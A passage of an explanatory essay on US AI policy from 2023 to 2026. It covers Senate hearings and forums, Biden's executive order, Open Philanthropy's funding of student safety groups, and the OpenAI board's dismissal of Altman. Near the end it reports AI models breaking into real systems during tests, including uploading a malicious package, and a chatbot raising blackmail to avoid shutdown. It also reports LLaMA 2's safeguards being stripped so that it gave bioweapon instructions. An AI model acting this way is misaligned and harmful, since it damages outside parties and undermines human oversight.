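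Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed international inspections the following week, in a blog post. They wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, to inspect AI systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. In September the Post wrote that Altman had "previously testified" that such an agency was needed. That is roughly right, since he had told the senators that the licensing agency might be global, but the Post's report of his testimony had mentioned only a domestic one.

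The senators treated Altman gently. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, called him "night and day compared to other CEOs". About 60 members of Congress had dined with him the evening before and watched ChatGPT write a speech about naming a post office. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, criticised OpenAI for depending on Microsoft and told lawmakers to be wary of an industry with so much money at stake. Yet Marcus, the sharpest critic in the room, ended by vouching that Altman was sincere when he talked about his fears.

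### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He planned a series of AI Insight Forums, where experts with different views would teach senators enough to write a law. In late August, Axios (2023) obtained the guest list for the first forum, and the Post credited Axios in its own story, which the Borneo Bulletin reprinted. The story named only current or former technology executives, among them Musk, Altman, Pichai, Nadella and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Consumer advocates told the Post that lawmakers were getting uncomfortably close to the companies they were supposed to regulate.

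AI ethicists complained that the early lists included no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers. Axios had reported that civil society groups and unions would attend, but it hadn't named any. By the time of the forum, Schumer had also invited Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher known for her work on bias in facial recognition.

The forum on 13 September lasted six hours. Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023) wrote the Post's report, which the Benton Institute (2023) lists as *Tech leaders including Musk, Zuckerberg call for government action on AI*. The Hill reported that there were 22 panelists and more than 60 senators in the audience. Schumer asked the guests whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

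This general agreement meant little, because the guests wanted different rules. According to the full story, which the Press Herald reprinted, some wanted a new regulator, while others wanted existing agencies to do the job, particularly the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also disagreed about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Meta's LLaMA 2 with $800 and a few hours' work, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet.

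Their exchange raises a problem for Altman's proposal for inspections, even though attendees reported some consensus for an international agency modelled on nuclear regulators. An inspector can approve a model when it is released, but the approval offers little protection if a stranger can remove the safeguards the following week.

Raji tried to shift the discussion from systems too capable for their makers to control to systems that don't work well enough. She pointed out that GPT-4 had done well on the medical school entrance exam, but that this did not make it fit for use in medicine. Shuler spoke about workers' fear of worse jobs and lower pay.

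The format annoyed several senators because Schumer had closed most of the meeting to the press and individual senators could not ask questions during the morning session. Elizabeth Warren told reporters that the people of Massachusetts had not sent her there "not to ask questions", and Hawley wanted the executives to testify in public, as Axios reported in *CEOs tell senators*. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and spoke at a later forum, defended the closed doors. He told Sage Lazzaro (2023) in *2023's most pleasant surprise* that the senators were well informed and nobody was performing for television.

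Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy "a consequential mistake". They had objected at the time, in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to see what the executives were asking for. Whether it prevented a law is less clear, because Congress had also failed to pass any comprehensive law on data privacy, social media or competition in the previous five years, despite many public hearings on all three.

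### How much was about extinction

In July, Zakrzewski (2023) revealed in *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT’s inaccuracy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records. The agency asked about false and damaging statements ChatGPT had made about people, and about a bug that had exposed some users' payment details. In one case, ChatGPT had accused a lawyer of sexual misconduct and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Altman called it "very disappointing" that the inquiry had begun with a leak, but he promised to cooperate and said he was confident OpenAI followed the law.

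On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet* (Lima and Zakrzewski, 2023), which the Indianapolis Business Journal reprinted, covered the signing. Companies building the most advanced systems had to test them for dangers and give the government the results before release. To require this, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents usually save for emergencies. An official admitted that the rule's threshold was so high that it probably would not "catch any system currently on the market".

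| Post story | Nearest it comes to extinction | Jobs, elections and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May | Tests for models that "go rogue"; comparisons with the atomic bomb | Elections at length, jobs in passing |
| FTC inquiry, July | Nothing | One mention of discrimination |
| Forum guest list, August | Nothing | Nothing |
| First forum, September | Biological weapons; a nuclear-style agency; Raji's doubts about uncontrollable AI | Jobs and bias at some length, elections briefly |
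| Executive order, October | A clause on AI overpowering humans; a mention of biological and nuclear weapons | Bias and jobs in the opening summary |

The word "extinction" does not appear in any of the five stories, as other outlets carried them. The October story mentions the possibility that AI "overpowers humans" only as a concern of the British government, which was about to hold a summit on the subject. The testing rule, which applied to models that did not exist yet, was the part of Biden's order closest to what the signers of the extinction statement wanted, but the reporters did not make the connection.

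They also left out a remark Musk made to journalists after the September forum. According to The Independent, he said the question was "one of civilizational risk" for all humans everywhere. The Post instead quoted his comparison with seat belts. For the most part, though, the reporters reflected Washington's own priorities. The FTC has no mandate to prevent human extinction. Schumer's nine forums heard 165 guests by December, and Lazzaro lists only one forum on "doomsday scenarios". The others dealt with subjects such as the workforce, elections, copyright and national security.

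Six weeks after the statement, a federal agency was investigating OpenAI over present harms, which is evidence against the charge that talk of extinction would distract politicians from them. Later events better support the Los Angeles Times's comparison with Facebook. Executives who asked for regulation were included in the discussions about it, and in September 2023 they were most of the participants reporters noticed.

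### What Congress has enacted

After the first forum, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told Axios that Congress could pass AI legislation within a year. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped run the forums, said Congress was not ready. Rounds was right, and in May 2024 Schumer's group published policy recommendations instead of a comprehensive bill. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress has since passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It has not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI.

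There is still no law, although members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In June a Democrat and a Republican in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman in 2023, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

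The Democrats won both chambers in those elections, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He listed jobs, energy bills and water for data centres among voters' worries, as a senator might have done in 2023. But he also asked the candidates to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, in case they advance "beyond our ability to control them".

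Van Hollen responded with a plan to require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Altman had suggested independent audits to the Senate three and a half years earlier.

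## Effective altruist money, student groups and OpenAI's board

In July 2023, the Post published Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The article described a few rich donors who had paid to spread the fear of extinction from AI, and the students they were helping to recruit. Among the donors, Tiku most closely examined Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

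### A course and a club at Stanford

Tiku began with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades. In 2018 he and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, began developing a first-year course on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and weapons that choose their own targets, but some cared more about a future AI that might destroy humanity. Tiku explained this fear better than the Post's story on the extinction statement had. She wrote that the AI in these scenarios "isn't necessarily sentient" and causes extinction in pursuit of some other goal, even a mundane one such as making paper clips.

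Tiku's main example of a student organiser was Gabriel Mukobi, who had just graduated. He had been concerned with animal welfare and at first found the theory hard to believe. He changed his mind after he joined Stanford's effective altruism club and saw how fast AI was improving. In 2022 he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, and published his recruiting plan, *The Tree of Life*, which is on the forum LessWrong. Organisers would attract a wide range of students with free food and books, use reading groups to find the interested and able ones, and mentor those students until they had jobs in the field. By the time of Tiku's story, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

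Tiku noted that Mukobi's email to Stanford students did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Mukobi had openly explained why in the plan, saying that people can work on AI alignment without being effective altruists and that the movement puts some suitable students off. Open Philanthropy's Bergal and Zabel reasoned similarly when they announced a fellowship for student organisers in August 2022. They wrote that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, "no fancy philosophy needed", and that paying organisers well would look less odd in an AI safety group than in one associated with cost-effective charity. The second reason is about appearances, so Tiku had grounds for pointing out the omission.

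Tiku was less fair to Mukobi when she quoted his intention to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". By leaving out the words that follow, "until we can establish a more solid reputation", she made a temporary precaution look like a settled policy. Mukobi's plan also makes an exception for asking professors to let organisers speak at the start of a class, and in June 2023 he added a note saying that the group had departed significantly from parts of the plan.

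Even the full sentence gives some support to Edwards's main complaint. He had found that writers on the movement's online forums revised their work in response to readers' comments, as if this were peer review. He called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Students who learn a subject mainly from people who already believe in it will seldom hear the best objections. But universities have lost ground in AI generally. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies and nonprofits do more and more of the safety research because they have more resources and move faster, just as companies took over building the most advanced models. Edwards told Tiku, however, that a new postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment as "a regular Stanford class".

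### Where half a billion dollars went

Tiku wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into "a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". In the sentence before, she described philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students". She listed think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research among the things the money had paid for, but a hurried reader would have inferred that most of it went to recruiting students.

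Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied the next day on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under a post by Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He accepted that the $500 million total fairly described eight years' spending, although it included some work on effective altruism and existential risk that was not about AI. Less than 5 percent had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. That is at most $25 million, or an average of about $3 million a year.

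The foundation's published grants are consistent with this. Open Philanthropy lists about $5.87 million for student-group organisers between 2022 and April 2024, spread over more than 100 places from Yale to Hanoi. That is roughly $50,000 per place, and many of the groups focused on effective altruism or other subjects rather than AI. Tiku's count of AI safety clubs is unclear. Tiku writes in one passage that Open Philanthropy supports dozens of them around the country, and in another that such groups have appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

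Tiku reported that an undergraduate leader could get up to $80,000 a year plus $14,500 for health insurance, and that a group could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses. Gertler explained that $80,000 was what a student might get for taking a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city. Most grants and nearly all group budgets were much smaller than these maximums. The typical group budget he gave comes to about $7,500, made up of $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

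Later terms for the fellowship support both accounts. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was paying full-time organisers in the United States a basic $5,500 to $7,000 a month, or up to $84,000 a year, so Tiku's maximum was realistic. But most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less, and undergraduates typically got $21 to $27 an hour. At the top rate, a student who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have earned about $12,000. Readers needed a figure like this beside the $80,000. Gertler, in turn, omitted a second, more selective scheme that Bergal and Zabel had announced along with the first. It offered more than $100,000 a year for two years, partly to support outstanding full-time organisers.

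Tiku's figure for Stanford, more than $1.5 million, is accurate. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 in December 2019, according to its page *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, and another $1.5 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. The foundation's grant list also shows $630,000 in general support. Tiku connected the initiative with AI safety, but the first two grants were for education about global catastrophic risks in general. They funded the work of Luby and Edwards, so Open Philanthropy also funded the story's most prominent sceptic about an AI takeover.

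Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about whether the story was fair. In the comments under Lizka's post, Nathan Young called it "within tolerance" and its tone "pretty supportive". Jeff Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to get the facts right but had chosen belittling words, such as "enthralled" and "dorm-room musings". Tiku had also described a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, about the foundation's decision to prioritise AI risk. Kaufman objected to her adding that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic, which did not exist in 2016. He was right about the dates, but the connection was relevant by 2023 because the student clubs were helping members find jobs at AI start-ups.

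### What a donor can explain

The critics Tiku quoted cared more about the money's effect on the debate than about the sums. Timnit Gebru said that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists repeated the charge of distraction, citing neglected harms such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and models trained on artists' work without payment. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained instead that fears about AI would hold the technology back.

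Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told the ethicists that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that both it and the more distant dangers arose from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. That explanation fits only some of Gebru's examples. A lender may not intend its software to discriminate, but a company that trains a model on artists' pictures without paying them does so deliberately, and no advance in alignment would stop that. Levine also said that Open Philanthropy concentrated on theoretical risks because others had neglected them as speculative, just as they had neglected pandemics before the coronavirus.

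The Post's April guide had traced the funding of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's nonprofit. According to the text on ITPro Today, MIRI received $1.6 million from Peter Thiel in its early years, then about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy in five grants between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy clearly helped to keep MIRI going, but it did not share all of MIRI's views. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records that Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant of $500,000 despite serious doubts about the research. When Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years in 2017, it recalled that it had found the work's technical quality hard to judge.

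Donors' money helps explain why the idea spread. It paid for clubs, courses, salaries and the surveys of AI researchers that politicians and journalists quoted. It is uncertain how much difference the clubs made. Bergal and Zabel reported a survey of people working on the projects that Open Philanthropy valued most. Local effective altruism groups received 6 to 7 percent of the credit these people gave to sources connected with effective altruism for their choice of career, including about 4 to 5 percent for student groups. Many respondents nevertheless named a student group among their most important influences.

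Some people held the belief before it attracted much funding. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in a personal post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, that he had held a view close to Yudkowsky's since 2010, six years before the foundation made AI a priority. Geoffrey Hinton became worried through working with recent models, decades after he was a student.

None of this shows whether the idea is true. Open Philanthropy would have funded the same clubs whether the danger was real or imaginary, as long as its staff believed in it. The funding does weaken arguments that rely on how many people agree. If a foundation pays for groups that teach a conclusion, pick out the students who find it convincing and help them into jobs, those students' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the conclusion independently. But an argument or experiment that outsiders can check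 is no weaker because of who paid for it. Similarly, Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them.

### The directors who dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The next day De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, reported that two of the directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked for think tanks backed by Open Philanthropy. Toner was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and McCauley was at the Rand Corporation. Toner held the board seat that had been Karnofsky's. Open Philanthropy had put $30 million into OpenAI to gain that seat and steer the company towards safety. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario had left OpenAI to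 start Anthropic.

These connections show that the foundation had bought a voice in OpenAI's governance, but not why the directors acted. De Vynck and his colleagues cited unnamed people who described a struggle between Altman's push to sell products and the safety concerns of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member. They presented this as part of a wider conflict between commerce and a "near-religious movement" to keep AI under human control, but acknowledged that questions remained about what had prompted the decision. A reader could easily have concluded that effective altruists had removed Altman because they feared extinction.

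Two facts in the same story count against that conclusion. Toner and McCauley held only two of the six seats, so they needed the votes of Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, and the reporters linked neither man to Open Philanthropy. The reporters also quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety practices and was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The memo is not conclusive, because Lightcap had not taken part in the decision and had good reason to reassure employees.

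Later evidence mostly supports the explanation that the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a podcast interview that May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

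But the board's distrust of Altman is hard to separate from fear about AI. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Ara's opinion article *Will AI lead us to extinction* quotes the journalist Cade Metz as writing that directors with ties to the rationalist movement, which overlaps with effective altruism, "could not trust him to build AI for the benefit of humanity". Directors who expected AI to become dangerous would have had more reason than most to mind being misled. Their ties to the movement may therefore have affected how seriously they took Altman's conduct, even if donors had no part in the decision.

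The aftermath of Altman's firing also showed how little power the board seat carried. He returned within five days, after most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley lost their places on the board.

### Paid creators and the incidents of 2026

In April 2026 the Post covered the movement's money again in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. After a decade of trying to persuade elite institutions, safety groups were paying people with large online audiences. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of their output in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and wrote on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

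This money paid for work that reached large audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the popular science series SciShow received 1.8 million. The fellowship's organisers estimated in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that their first group's work had received more than seven million views.

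There is less evidence that the money changed people's beliefs. The Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, told the Post that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". What attracts viewers is more troubling. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success at first with one about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmail as a way to stay switched on. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

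The Post also stated that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but it cited no survey. Its statement covered only imminent danger, and the typical researcher in the 2023 survey did see some risk of such a catastrophe eventually.

Supporters of the AI industry were spending money too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote largely pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. One who did named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published two months earlier, made the familiar charge that supposedly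 independent groups warning about AI had interested backers.

The most widely seen warning of the year was a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that it drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in May 2024. According to Fortune, the argument had hardly changed, but the public and politicians were more willing to listen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still works there, responded by putting the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios also described Washington as already "rattled by OpenAI's Hugging Face incident", one of several that summer in which AI models entered outside systems during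 tests.

Anthropic disclosed four such cases of its own. Its staff had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

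Edwards told Tiku in 2023 that an AI takeover of all the computers needed to end humanity was "not happening", because there were too many humans in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. The incidents weaken his reason, because people designed and ran these tests and the models still reached systems that nobody meant them to touch. They do not refute his conclusion, since the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and breaking into a few companies is very far from controlling the world's computers. In 2023 Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the rapid releases that followed had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.
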